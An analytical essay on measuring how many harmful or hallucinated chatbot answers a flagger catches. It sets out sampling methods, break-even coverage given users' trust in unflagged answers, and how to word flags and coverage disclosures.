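The auditors first have to decide what counts as harmful and write a guide for the people who label answers. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, labelled 800 answers from real chatbot conversations and found hallucinations in 31.4%. But about a third of these conflicted with the user's request rather than with the facts. One user asked how to make amphetamines, and the chatbot described the drug instead. A company that wants to flag false statements wouldn't count that answer, and dropping all such cases would change both the amount of harm counted and the flagger's coverage. The guide should also specify whether refusals and omissions count. The developers of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, described in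 *MAM-AI* (2026), rejected one model as a judge of hallucinations partly because it counted both.

The next step is to draw two random samples from the same period, one of flagged answers and one of unflagged answers. The unflagged sample has to include answers that the flagger never examined. Recording which answers it never examined will show whether the company needs a better flagger or just needs to run the flagger on a larger share of answers.

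People should then label the two samples, mixed together, without seeing the flags. Labellers who saw the flags might follow them even when the flags were wrong, as Horne and Nevo's readers did, and miss the same errors as the flagger. That would make coverage look better than it is.

Multiplying the harmful share of each sample by the size of the group it came from gives estimates of how many harmful answers the flagger caught and how many it missed. These two numbers give an estimate of its coverage. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes this calculation for document searches.

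### An example with 100,000 answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers in a month and the flagger flags 10,500 of them. Auditors find that 57% of the flagged answers are harmful, so the flagger caught about 6,000. They also label 400 of the 89,500 unflagged answers and find 18 harmful ones, or 4.5%. At that rate, the flagger missed about 4,000 harmful answers, so its estimated coverage is 6,000 out of 10,000, or 60%.

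A different sample of 400 answers would have given a somewhat different result. The usual 95% interval for the residual risk is 4.5% plus or minus 1.96 × √(0.045 × 0.955 / 400), or roughly 2.5% to 6.5%. The flagger may therefore have missed between 2,200 and 5,800 harmful answers, which corresponds to coverage from about 73% down to 51%.

The flagged sample adds much less uncertainty. If it also contained 400 answers, the true value behind the 57% could be anywhere from 52% to 62%, but that alone would move coverage between 58% and 62%. Most of the labelling budget should therefore go to unflagged answers. Labelling about 2,000 of them would narrow the coverage range to roughly 55% to 65%.

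Auditing the flags is still necessary. If the company assumed every flag was right, it would count 10,500 harmful answers as caught and put coverage at 72%. Wei and colleagues had to make this assumption when they studied how many personal attacks Reddit's moderators removed, because they had incomplete records of the removed comments, so they treat their Reddit figures as upper bounds.

The simple interval above is also a little optimistic. Webber found that intervals of this type tend to contain the true coverage less often than they should, and recommends one that in effect adds half a harmful and half a harmless item to each sample. For the 18 in 400, the recommended interval gives a residual risk of about 2.8% to 6.9% and coverage of about 49% to 71%.

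Estimates from small samples can be badly off. In one of Webber's examples, a search finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, so its true coverage is 25%. The other 3,000 make up 3% of the 100,000 documents it didn't return. Auditors sample 100 returned documents and 100 unreturned ones, and their estimates of coverage average 31%. About one time in twenty, the unreturned sample contains no relevant documents, and the estimate is 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own systems therefore have a reason to keep samples small. A buyer who hears that a flagger has 95% coverage should ask how many unflagged answers somebody read to get that figure.

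The topics of the 18 missed answers also matter. If they were distributed as in the earlier example of a flagger that relied on outdated documents, about 17 would concern rates, fees or deadlines. Knowing that would be more useful than knowing whether average coverage is 55% or 65%.

### Rare harms need far more labels

Suppose the auditors find no harmful answers among the 400. If a share p of unflagged answers is harmful, the chance that n random draws contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest plausible share when the sample contains no harmful answers. For 400 draws it is 0.75%, so the flagger could still have missed up to about 670 harmful answers among the 89,500.

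A few hundred labels can be enough to measure missed factual errors, because such errors are common. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.8% to 22.0% of answers from four models OpenAI has since superseded had at least one major incorrect claim. Abusive or dangerous answers are far rarer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with its GPT-5.6 Sol model would violate the company's harassment policy. A flagger with 60% coverage would leave 3.4 of those unflagged, so auditors would have to read about 29,000 unflagged answers for each miss they found. A sample of 400 unflagged answers with no misses would be compatible with any coverage from under 1% to 100%.

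Wei and colleagues calculated how many labels it takes to estimate the harmful share of a group to within a fifth of its true value. A random sample needs about 1,500 labels if the share is 5.9%, 9,500 if it is 1%, and 96,000 if it is 0.1%.

Labelling mistakes also matter more when harm is rare. If labellers wrongly call 1% of harmless answers harmful, they will report about 1,000 imaginary misses per 100,000 answers, far outnumbering the 3.4 real ones. OpenAI labelled its simulated conversations automatically and warns that such labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours. Asking a second person to check each apparent miss is a fairly easy remedy, because there are few to check.

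Auditors need fewer labels if they sample more heavily where they expect misses, such as just below the flagger's threshold. Suppose 9,500 of the 89,500 unflagged answers scored in that range and 30% of them are harmful, compared with 1.5% of the other 80,000. To get the most precise estimate from 400 labels, the auditors should label 124 of the 9,500 near the threshold, nearly three times their proportional share, and 276 of the rest. The range for coverage then narrows to about 52% to 69%. A simple random sample would need about 700 labels to get a range that narrow.

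The auditors must scale up the results from each group separately. If they pooled the 400 labels, they would find about 41 harmful answers and put the residual risk at 10%, more than double the true figure.

In practice, nobody knows the harmful shares in advance. Wei and colleagues recommend using a classifier to sort unflagged items into equal-sized groups by score, labelling a small pilot sample from each, and giving more labels to groups where the pilot results vary most. The best version reduced the number of labels needed by up to half in their simulations and by 15% to 42% on six Reddit forums. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias it, because people still supply the labels. This only holds if auditors keep sampling low-scoring items too. A flagger that relies on outdated documents will give an outdated answer a low score, so its worst misses may be far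 below the threshold.

Another option is to produce more harmful output on purpose. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes prompts the company wrote to elicit images that break its rules. One version of the model produced so few of these images that OpenAI ran the prompts again to measure coverage more accurately. This method gives plenty of cases, but it measures coverage only of the harms testers thought of, which may be easier or harder to detect than those in everyday use.

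### Where to set the threshold

Lowering the threshold raises both coverage and the false flag rate, and an audit can measure by how much. If the developer in the example lowered it enough to flag the 9,500 answers just below the current threshold, the results would change as follows.

| | Current threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers | 10,500 | 20,000 |
| Coverage | 60% | 88% |
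| False flag rate | 5% | 12% |
| Flagged answers that are harmful | 57% | 44% |
| Residual risk | 4.5% | 1.5% |

Residual risk falls by two-thirds, but one answer in five now carries a flag, and most of the flags are wrong. Users who notice may stop taking flags seriously, as the students did when their monitoring aid gave false alarms. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* recommends favouring whichever error harms the product less, so a clinical tool would be set to allow more false flags than a consumer chatbot. The coverage a flag needs to do more good than harm has to be calculated separately.

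An audit that records the scores can estimate this whole table without new labels. A coverage figure means little without the false flag rate at the same threshold, since a flagger that flags everything has 100% coverage.

### How current flaggers perform

Ren and colleagues asked six open models to find the hallucinations in the study's 800 real answers. Coverage ranged from 28% for Mistral 7B, a small model, to 72% for Gemma 3 27B. Letting several models vote didn't beat the best single model on any measure, probably because the models tended to make the same mistakes. These models are well behind today's best, as are the chatbots that wrote the answers in 2023.

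Newer models can do much better, at least on some material. *HalluPeer* (2026) tests detectors on 1,161 authentic peer reviews of scientific papers, in which experts had found 20 hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of them and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the sound reviews. The open model Qwen3-32B, after training for the task, caught all 20 but wrongly flagged 22.1%. The catch rates are rough because there were so few hallucinations. By the 3/n rule, even a detector that catches 20 out of 20 could be missing up to about 15% of hallucinations.

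Detectors can also have high coverage because they flag too much. *HalluDetect* (2025) tests an off-the-shelf detector called HHEM 2.1 on a legal chatbot's answers. It caught 98% of the hallucinations, but only 28% of its flags were correct, partly because it also flagged suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks. A detector built for the chatbot, using GPT-4o mini, caught 94%, and 54% of its flags were correct. *MAM-AI* used GPT-5 to recheck every answer flagged by a detector called Lynx, because only 36% to 57% of Lynx's flags were correct. Rechecking flagged answers removes false flags but can't recover anything the detector missed.

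OpenAI reports that its filters for harmful content caught 658 of the 685 rule-breaking images made by the standard version of Images 2.0, and 406 of the 464 made by the version that reasons first. These filters block images instead of flagging them, and a model, not a person, judged which images broke the rules.

| Flagger | Test set | Coverage | False flag rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
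| Mistral 7B (Ren and colleagues) | 800 real chatbot answers | 28% | 8% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Ren and colleagues) | 800 real chatbot answers | 72% | 28% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (*HalluPeer*) | 1,161 peer reviews | 85% | 0.3% | 85% |
| Trained Qwen3-32B (*HalluPeer*) | 1,161 peer reviews | 100% | 22% | 7% |
| HHEM 2.1 (*HalluDetect*) | Legal chatbot answers | 98% | – | 28% |
| Custom detector (*HalluDetect*) | Legal chatbot answers | 94% | – | 54% |
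| Images 2.0 filters (OpenAI) | Images from hostile prompts | 96% | – | – |
| Same, reasoning version (OpenAI) | Images from hostile prompts | 88% | – | – |

(The false flag rates for the 800 chatbot answers, and the last column for the peer reviews, are calculated from the published figures.)

The OpenAI results also show that an overall safety rate can hide a change in the filters' coverage. About 99% of attempts ended safely with either version, even though the filters missed 12.5% of the bad images from the reasoning version and 4% from the other. The reasoning version made fewer bad images, which offset the filters' lower coverage.

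Published figures for classifiers of harmful text are harder to use. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) scores the company's free moderation model from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. These scores average over all thresholds, so a developer can't tell the model's coverage at a particular threshold. The tests also date from September 2024. The comparison by Artificial Analysis separates coverage from false flags, but it tested the classifiers only on users' prompts, and a harmless prompt can still get a harmful answer.

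### Why coverage in use may be lower

Some test sets make detection artificially easy. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined 22 methods for detecting hallucinations, most of which use a model's internal activity. In four of the six test sets, the prompt contained the answer. On one of these, a simple comparison of wording, with no access to the model, could rank a hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a correct one 98% of the time. On RAGTruth, a set of expert-labelled, freely written answers, all 22 methods scored between 43% and 57% on the same measure, where guessing scores 50%. One of the 22 compares repeated responses, much as NVIDIA's warning mode does.

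Coverage also changes with the topic. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports a detector that caught 66%, 69% or 88% of hallucinations, depending on which set of trivia and research questions the model had answered, with false flags capped at 30%. The classifier of harmful answers in *GLiGuard* (2026) scored 88.9 on one test set and 75.0 on another, on a measure that combines coverage with the share of flags that are correct. When a company launches its chatbot in a new field, its old coverage figure will therefore probably be wrong, though not necessarily too high. The off-the-shelf detector on the legal chatbot, for example, erred mainly by flagging too much.

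There is little evidence about languages other than English. Ren and colleagues kept only English conversations to simplify labelling. OpenAI reports that its moderation model became more accurate across forty languages but gives no figure for any of them. A company with many Portuguese-speaking users would need to audit Portuguese answers separately.

Subtle errors are harder to catch than blatant ones. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compares an automatic detector with human labels on a small set of financial texts. The detector caught 98.9% of overt hallucinations but only 53.4% of errors in the size of a figure. If nine in ten errors in a test set were overt and the rest were errors in the size of a figure, the detector's measured coverage would be 94%. In a product where only half were overt, it would catch 76%.

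Labellers don't always agree about what is harmful. The three people who labelled the first 400 answers for Ren and colleagues reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.59, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A test set limited to answers that all labellers agree on would leave out many that are hard to flag correctly. An audit should keep the disputed answers and report coverage with and without them.

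Some harmful answers look fine to anyone but an expert. A labeller who doesn't know tenancy law will probably pass an answer that gives the wrong notice period. To judge whether generated images could help a novice make dangerous substances, OpenAI used a bioweapons expert. If labellers overlook the same share of harmful answers in the flagged and unflagged samples, the errors cancel out and estimated coverage stays at 60%. But the harmful answers a flagger misses are likely to be the less obvious ones. If labellers recognised all the harmful flagged answers but overlooked a third of the harmful unflagged ones, estimated coverage would rise to 69%, and labelling more answers wouldn't correct it. An expert could measure this error by rechecking a random part of the unflagged sample, including answers the first labellers passed.

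These problems are reasons to audit the product itself, and to repeat the audit when the model, reference documents or users change. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, considers measurement after deployment necessary but says validated methods for it are still at an early stage.

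## How much a flagger must catch to do more good than harm

If an audit finds that a flagger catches 60% of harmful answers, whether that is enough depends on how users react to flags and to their absence. Flags make users warier of the harmful answers that carry them but less wary of the ones the flagger missed. Break-even coverage is the share of harmful answers the flagger must catch for these two effects to cancel out.

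Suppose that without flags, users accept a share a of harmful answers, meaning that they believe them or act on them without checking. A flag lowers this share by w for the answers that carry it, and the presence of flags raises it by u for the answers the flagger missed. If coverage is k, the share of all harmful answers that users accept is

k(a − w) + (1 − k)(a + u) = a + u − k(u + w)

This is lower than a only if k, the share of harmful answers the flagger catches, is greater than the break-even coverage, u/(u + w). If warnings lower trust in flagged answers as much as missing warnings raise it in unflagged ones, the flagger has to catch half of the harmful answers. If the warning effect is three times as large, it has to catch a quarter.

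### Break-even coverage in the published experiments

The experiments on headlines and images measured both effects, so their results give rough values for break-even coverage.

| Experiment | Fall for labelled items (w) | Rise for unlabelled items (u) | Break-even coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, "Disputed" | 0.032 | 0.011 | 26% | 50% |
| Pennycook and colleagues, "FALSE" | 13.7 points | 6.4 points | 32% | 75% |
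| Pawelczyk and colleagues, all unlabelled images | 0.092 | 0.019 | 17% | 50% |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, unlabelled fakes only | 0.092 | 0.011 | 11% | 50% |

(The break-even figures are new calculations from the effects that the papers report. The second row concerns willingness to share false headlines, and the others concern ratings from 0 to 1.)

Pennycook and colleagues estimate that warnings will increase the average perceived accuracy and spread of fake news if fact-checkers tag fewer than a third of false headlines. That matches the 32% from their second study but is a little high for the first. They also describe the implied truth effect as roughly a third the size of the warning effect, which would put the break-even at 25%, not 33%. They add that the implied truth effect may be smaller if people believe most headlines go unchecked, which would also lower the break-even.

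Coverage was well above break-even in all these experiments, so the labels reduced overall acceptance of false items. In the second headline study, willingness to share false headlines fell from 29.8% to about 21%. If coverage had been 10% and people had reacted the same way, willingness to share them would have risen to about 34%.

The estimates are imprecise. In the first headline study, the break-even ranges from 13% to 35% across the 95% interval for u alone, and from 18% to 46% across the 95% interval for w alone. The German figures depend on whether unlabelled fakes gained as much as unlabelled photographs, which the study was too small to establish. In *It Works When It Works*, the total effect on unlabelled AI images was close to zero, which would put the break-even close to zero.

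Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest combining their results with an estimate of coverage to weigh the costs and benefits of labelling. Rijsbosch and colleagues found platform labels on 33% of the deepfakes they identified. With that coverage and the German effects, labels would lower the average rating of fakes by about 0.018, a small net benefit. But Pawelczyk and colleagues warn against judging labels only by the ratio of the two effects, because even a small rise in trust could do a lot of damage across a whole platform. Break-even coverage has the same limitation, since it shows whether flags help or hurt but not by how much.

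### A worked case for AI answers

The same formula applies to checking as well as belief. Suppose users of the chatbot in the running example check half of all its answers before it has flags, and a check always reveals any harm. Once flags appear, they check 90% of flagged answers but only 20% of unflagged ones. These rates are invented, because no published study seems to have measured them.

| | Harmful answers | Accepted without flags | Accepted with flags |
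|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 30 | 6 |
| Missed | 40 | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 38 |

Users' acceptance of harmful answers falls by 40 percentage points when the answers are flagged and rises by 30 when they are missed, so a flagger must catch more than 30/70, or about 43%, of harmful answers to reduce the number users accept. If it catches 60%, users accept 12 fewer of every 100 harmful answers than they would without flags. If it catches 30%, they accept 59 instead of 50.

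Some current AI checkers would not reach 43%. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, so combining checkers may be a good way to pass break-even. Combining them would probably also produce more false flags, which Litvak did not measure.

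The break-even also depends on how careful users were before flags. Suppose an editor used to check 95% of answers and now checks 99% of flagged ones and 60% of unflagged ones. Flags can hardly make this editor more careful, so the break-even is 90%. The break-even is only 5% for a casual user who used to check 5% of answers and now checks 60% of flagged ones and 2% of unflagged ones.

Much of the harm in the main example comes from users checking less overall. They checked 500 of every 1,000 answers before the flags and check about 274 afterwards. If they still checked 500 and gave the flagged answers priority, they would check about 45% of the unflagged answers and accept about 28 harmful answers instead of 38. The break-even would then be about 11%.

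An organisation can enforce this by continuing its ordinary review of unflagged cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When reviewers looked only at cases the AI had flagged, 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors if the AI caught every error it could detect, and 17 did if it caught fewer. When ordinary review of unflagged cases continued, those numbers rose to 27 and 25, so missed errors mattered less.

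An experiment on correcting machine transcripts may show what happens near break-even. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) compared an interface that highlighted words with low confidence scores from the speech recogniser with one that had no highlights. The odds that participants changed an error were 2.64 times as high if it was highlighted. Yet their corrections reduced the word error rate by an average of 0.48 with highlights and 0.47 without. Participants may have corrected more of the highlighted errors and fewer of the others, or the highlighted errors may simply have been easier to spot, in which case the highlights neither helped nor harmed. Seven participants said they ignored the highlights after a while. Translators in the study by Sarti and colleagues, by contrast, did better even with incomplete highlights.

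### When the missed harms are worse

The formula so far treats all harmful answers as equally bad. If a missed harm is on average s times as bad as a flagged one, the break-even becomes su/(su + w). With s = 3, the 32% from the second headline study rises to 58%, and the 43% for the chatbot rises to 69%.

If a missed harm is three times as bad as a flagged one, the running example's flagger, with 60% coverage, does more harm than good. Without flags, users accept 30 of the harms it would flag and 20 of those it would miss. Counting each flagged harm as 1 and each missed harm as 3, the total damage is 90. With flags, users accept 6 and 32, for a total of 102. They accept 12 fewer harmful answers, but the damage increases. If flagged harms were instead three times as bad as missed ones, the flagger would need to catch only 20% of harms to break even.

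Calculating the effect separately for each kind of harm is probably easier. The flagger in the earlier example, which relied on outdated documents, caught 3 of the 40 harmful answers about rates and deadlines and 57 of the 60 others. At the checking rates above, users with flags would accept about 30 harmful answers about rates and deadlines instead of 20, and about 8 of the others instead of 30. The total is still 38, but the tenant who asks about a notice period is worse off than with no flags.

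Real checkers also vary by type of error, though perhaps less. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on 90 mistakes planted in AI research papers. It caught 60.0% overall, ranging from 53.8% of the mistakes in cross-references to 66.7% of those in mathematics. All of these rates are between 43% and 69%, so whether such a checker did more good than harm could depend entirely on how serious its misses were. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that no system caught were all omissions, which Litvak made by deleting information from a paper. If a flagger never catches a certain kind of harm, its flags can't make people less likely to accept that harm and may well make them more likely to.

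### Reactions change with the flagger

The formula treats u and w as fixed, but both depend on how good users think the flagger is. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once with help from an imperfect alarm. When the alarm's silence was right 10 percentage points more often, people accepted it without checking about 9 points more often. They also checked about 9 points less often, though that estimate comes from only two articles. People switched from mostly checking to mostly accepting when silence was right about 60% of the time. In the running example, 95.5% of unflagged answers are harmless, so if the pattern holds for chatbots, users might check very few of them.

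A better flagger therefore makes each miss more dangerous, but it also leaves fewer misses. Suppose users check half of all answers when they have no flagger, and check half a percentage point fewer of the unflagged ones for every point of coverage they believe the flagger has. If they know its real coverage, they check 20% of unflagged answers at 60% coverage and 5% at 90%. The share of misses they accept rises from 80% to 95%, but the number they accept falls from 32 to 9.5 per 100 harmful answers. The flagger breaks even at only 20% coverage, because users of a poor flagger stay cautious.

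Improving a flagger may do harm if its reputation improves faster than its coverage. If a company raised coverage from 60% to 65% but its advertising led users to assume 90%, they would accept about 40 harmful answers, slightly more than the 38 they accepted before the improvement.

False flags weaken the warning effect. The lower threshold considered earlier raises coverage from 60% to 88%, but makes most flags wrong. If users still checked 90% of flagged answers, they would accept only about 18 harmful ones. If they checked 70%, they would accept 36, hardly better than at the old threshold. If they checked only half, the flag would have no warning effect, and they would accept about 54, more than without flags. Users might offset some of this harm by checking more unflagged answers, as the students with the faulty monitoring aid relied less on the absence of an alert.

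Some false alarms are still worth having. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a system that gave four false alarms for every miss improved people's accuracy and their performance on a second task. The running example has about one false flag per miss at the current threshold and about nine at the lower threshold, so the best threshold might be between the two. But the right ratio surely depends on how rare the harm is and how long a check takes.

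Users may also follow flags from software more closely than flags from people. *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024), a study of messaging apps, found that participants followed fact-check labels most closely when the labels were attributed to AI. Following flags more closely would increase the warning effect and lower the break-even catch rate, but it would also make false flags more harmful.

### Counting the harmless answers

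Break-even coverage doesn't account for the effect of flags on harmless answers. Users benefit when they trust sound unflagged answers more or waste less time checking them. In the second headline study, willingness to share true headlines rose by 3.6 percentage points, while willingness to share false ones fell by 8.7 points overall.

One way to include this is to measure the gap between acceptance of harmless and harmful answers. If acceptance of harmless answers rises by t on average, flags widen the gap when coverage exceeds (u − t)/(u + w). For the second headline study, this lowers the coverage needed from 32% to 14%. In the first, ratings of true headlines rose at least as much as those of unlabelled false ones, so any coverage would have widened the gap.

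Labels on harmless items can reverse this. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, participants treated the "AI-generated" label somewhat like a harm flag, so it was in effect a flagger with 50% coverage and a 50% false flag rate. Belief in false claims fell with a label about as much as it rose without one, so the break-even coverage was also about 50%. The labels therefore had roughly no overall effect on belief in false claims, and they made people doubt true ones.

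A team may also reasonably accept a flagger below break-even if checking answers takes a lot of work. At 30% coverage, for every 1,000 answers, the chatbot's users accept 9 more harmful ones than they would without flags, but make about 250 fewer checks. Saving roughly 27 checks for each extra harmful answer accepted may be acceptable for film trivia, but it is far too risky for drug doses.

### Justified trust can still do harm

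The experiments give little support for blaming the harm on irrational users. In the second headline study, a reader who knew the mix of headlines should have become 30 percentage points more confident in an unstamped one, but willingness to share rose by only 3.6 points for true headlines and 6.4 for false ones. This comparison is loose because sharing a headline isn't the same as believing it. The first headline study and the German study asked for ratings instead, and these rose by the equivalent of about 1 and 2 points, when a rise of about 17 was warranted. On average, people trusted unlabelled items too little, though some individuals may have trusted them too much.

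Even when readers are right to trust unflagged items more, they also place that added trust in the items the flagger missed. The ideal reader in the second headline study would go from 50% to 80% confident in each of the four false headlines without a stamp, and so would be more wrong about them.

If only belief counts, the break-even coverage for a consistent reader is the share of all items that carry a flag, f. This reader's losses and gains of belief balance across all items, as in the running example, so fw = (1 − f)u, which rearranges to u/(u + w) = f. Any flagger that flags harmful items more often than harmless ones catches more than that share of the harmful items, so it reduces the reader's average belief in them.

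Real readers came fairly close to this rule or did better. In the first headline study, 25% of the headlines carried a label and the break-even was 26%. In the second, the figures were 37.5% and 32%, and in the German study they were 25% and 17%. People reacted too weakly to both labels and missing labels, but they didn't greatly overweight missing labels relative to labels.

In the running example, 10.5% of answers are flagged, so the break-even coverage for a consistent user's beliefs is also 10.5%. For a user who wrongly assumes 95% coverage, it is 14%, still far below the real coverage of 60%.

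The chatbot's 43% is so much higher because it concerns checking, and a small change in belief can cause a large change in behaviour. For example, a user might check any answer with more than a 5% risk of harm. Without flags, the risk is 10%, so the user checks everything and accepts no harmful answers. With flags, the risk of an unflagged answer is 4.5%, so the user stops checking those and accepts all 40 harmful answers that the flagger missed, despite having no excess trust. The user may think that saving 895 checks is worth accepting 40 harmful answers. But when a customer service agent saves time this way, the customers receive the harmful answers.

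### What a team has to supply

No single coverage figure is safe for every product. With the reactions assumed here, break-even coverage ranges from 5% for a casual user to 90% for a careful editor, and one change in severity raises it from 43% to 69%. A team needs the following inputs to calculate the figure for its own product.

| Input | Value in the example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
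| Harmful answers that users accept without flags | 50% | A test with users |
| Flagged harmful answers that users accept | 10% | The same test |
| Missed harmful answers that users accept | 80% | The same test |
| Coverage for each kind of harm | 7.5% for rates and deadlines, 95% for the rest | An audit |
| Severity of missed harms relative to flagged ones | 1 or 3 | Incident records and expert judgment |
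| Cost of a needless check or a rejected sound answer | Not set | The team's own estimate |

The team should measure the first three for each main group of users, since an average over casual users and experts could hide serious harm to the experts' work.

The team should also compare the low end of its coverage range with the high end of its break-even range. The earlier audit of 400 unflagged answers put coverage between about 49% and 71%, all above the break-even of 43%. But if users accept 20% of flagged harmful answers and 85% of missed ones, the break-even is 54%, which falls within the coverage range, so the team can no longer be sure that its flags do more good than harm.

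## What to show and say on unflagged answers

A team that can't raise its flagger's coverage can still try to change how users react to a missing flag. If better wording or design halved the effect of missing flags in the worked case, break-even coverage would fall from 43% to about 27%.

There are six main options, and a product can combine them. Researchers seem to have tested only pass marks as a remedy for this side effect, and only with headlines. The evidence for the other five comes from experiments on something similar and, in places, only from arithmetic.

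### Pass marks

In the second headline study by Pennycook and colleagues, "TRUE" stamps removed the implied truth effect, apparently because they made clear that headlines without a stamp had not been checked. A classifier that scores every answer checks them all, so all 895 unflagged answers in the running example would get a pass mark, including the 40 harmful ones.

The mark might not make those 40 much more believable than they already were. In the headline study, people were not significantly more willing to share headlines stamped "TRUE" than unstamped headlines when other headlines were stamped "FALSE".

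But that is an average, and a pass mark could influence users who ignore missing flags. Suppose again that half the users ignore them and stay at 90% trust, while the other half assume 95% coverage and reach 99.4%. If a pass mark brought everyone to 99.4%, the first half would go from 5.5 points too little trust to 3.9 points too much.

A citation is roughly like a pass mark, since a reader may take it as a sign that an answer has support. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), citations raised trust by 0.39 points on the study's rating scale. Random citations raised it by only about 0.13, so some participants apparently noticed that they didn't support the answer. If an answer gives a tenant the wrong notice period, a pass mark offers no source for the tenant to check.

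Small print probably won't stop people from trusting unflagged answers too much. In *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025) showed 2,239 Americans different labels for the same fish oil. Of those who saw no health claim, 53.9% thought the product was likely to reduce the risk of a heart attack, compared with 62.5% of those who saw "supports heart health". The figure was 60.3% in a third group, who saw an officially approved claim on the front and, in smaller type on the back, a caveat that the research was "supportive, but not conclusive". The two claims were worded differently, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to the caveat alone. Still, a claim with a caveat left people more convinced than no claim, and a green tick with an explanation in the help pages could easily do the same.

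Pass marks make most sense when the flagger leaves many answers unexamined. If it examined a random 750 of the 1,000 answers, a user who checked only the 250 unmarked answers would find 25 of the 40 unflagged harmful ones. A pass mark's wording should describe the check, not the answer. "No conflict found with our documents" remains true when a groundedness check misses an outdated figure, but "Verified" does not. Whether users would notice the difference is unknown.

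### A third state for answers the flagger can't judge

Marking the 250 unexamined answers "not assessed" would give users the same information as marking the ones that passed, and it would put the label on the answers that need more care. A team can also use this label for answers that the flagger examines but judges inaccurately.

The simplest way to choose which answers to mark "not assessed" is by topic. The flagger that relied on outdated documents missed nearly all the harmful answers about rates and deadlines but caught 95% of the other harmful answers. If the product showed "not assessed" on all 200 answers about rates and deadlines, it would lose 11 flags, 8 of which were wrong. Only 3 of the 706 answers left unmarked would be harmful, so users could be 99.6% confident that an unmarked answer was harmless. I think the best argument for this third state is that users who assume the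 flagger catches 95% of harmful answers would be right about the topics it covers, so the team wouldn't have to talk them out of that assumption.

The flagger's score is another way to choose which unflagged answers to mark "uncertain". In the audit of 100,000 answers, the 9,500 that scored just below the threshold contained about 2,850 of the roughly 4,050 missed harmful ones. Marking that group would put a caution on about 70% of the misses without adding any flags. Marking by score can't replace marking by topic, though, because a flagger with outdated documents gives an outdated answer a low score.

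In the closest experiment, by DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT's "unsure" verdicts made false headlines more believable, perhaps because of their wording. A third state for unchecked answers should therefore not comment on their content. For example, "We can't check answers about legal deadlines" is safer than "This may be correct".

More encouragingly, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people deal with AI errors, lists cues that have changed behaviour, including explicit statements that no source data exist. But "no data support this" is a stronger message than "nobody checked this". American supplement labels state that the Food and Drug Administration has not evaluated the claim, which is much closer to "not assessed", but the fish oil survey didn't test that notice.

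Some users may instead become too wary of unflagged answers, as readers seemed to do with unstamped headlines once others had "TRUE" stamps. Extra caution is reasonable for rates and deadlines, where one answer in five is harmful, but it wastes effort on film trivia that the flagger skipped.

People may also stop noticing a mark that appears on one answer in five. A company could inflate its reported coverage by marking every difficult answer "not assessed", so it should publish the share of answers with that mark alongside its coverage.

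### Coverage disclosures

Explaining the stamps to participants in the second headline study did not prevent the implied truth effect. Explanations may still help, since every group received one and the effect might have been larger without it. This explanation didn't tell participants how many of the unstamped headlines were false, which was what they most needed to know. They read it once, before judging 32 headlines.

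A better disclosure would appear next to the answer and state both the remaining risk and what the check can't detect. Here are some possible wordings.

| Wording | Mistake it could correct | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| "We don't check everything." | Thinking that every answer was checked | The gaps are small |
| "This check covers medical claims only." | Thinking that an answer about tenancy was checked | Unflagged medical claims are safe |
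| "It misses about 4 in 10 harmful answers." | Overestimating coverage | 4 in 10 unflagged answers are harmful |
| "About 1 in 20 answers without a flag is harmful." | Trusting the average unflagged answer too much | The risk is the same for every topic |
| "This check can't spot out-of-date rates or deadlines. Look these up before you act." | Trusting the riskiest answers too much | Everything else is safe |

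(The third and fourth wordings use the running example, where coverage is 60% and residual risk is 4.5%. The last assumes the flagger with outdated documents.)

"It misses about 4 in 10" is accurate but easy to misread. A user who took it to mean that 40% of unflagged answers are harmful would think an unflagged answer had a 60% chance of being harmless, well below the 90% chance it would have with no flagger. "About 1 in 20" avoids that mistake, but it badly understates the risk for a tenant asking about a notice period.

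The last wording has the best indirect support. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people detect its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three domains. Those descriptions covered the AI's own mistakes, not errors that a checker missed. The review found no study that varied the subject of the answers, so it has not been shown that people scrutinise a topic more because they know it is risky.

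No published experiment seems to have tested what happens when AI answers come with a stated miss rate. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people worked with an AI that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and those who saw more errors used it less. But they experienced the errors, whereas a disclosure only describes them. A real example, such as "Last month this check passed an answer with the wrong notice period," could plausibly make a company's disclosure more vivid, but this is untested.

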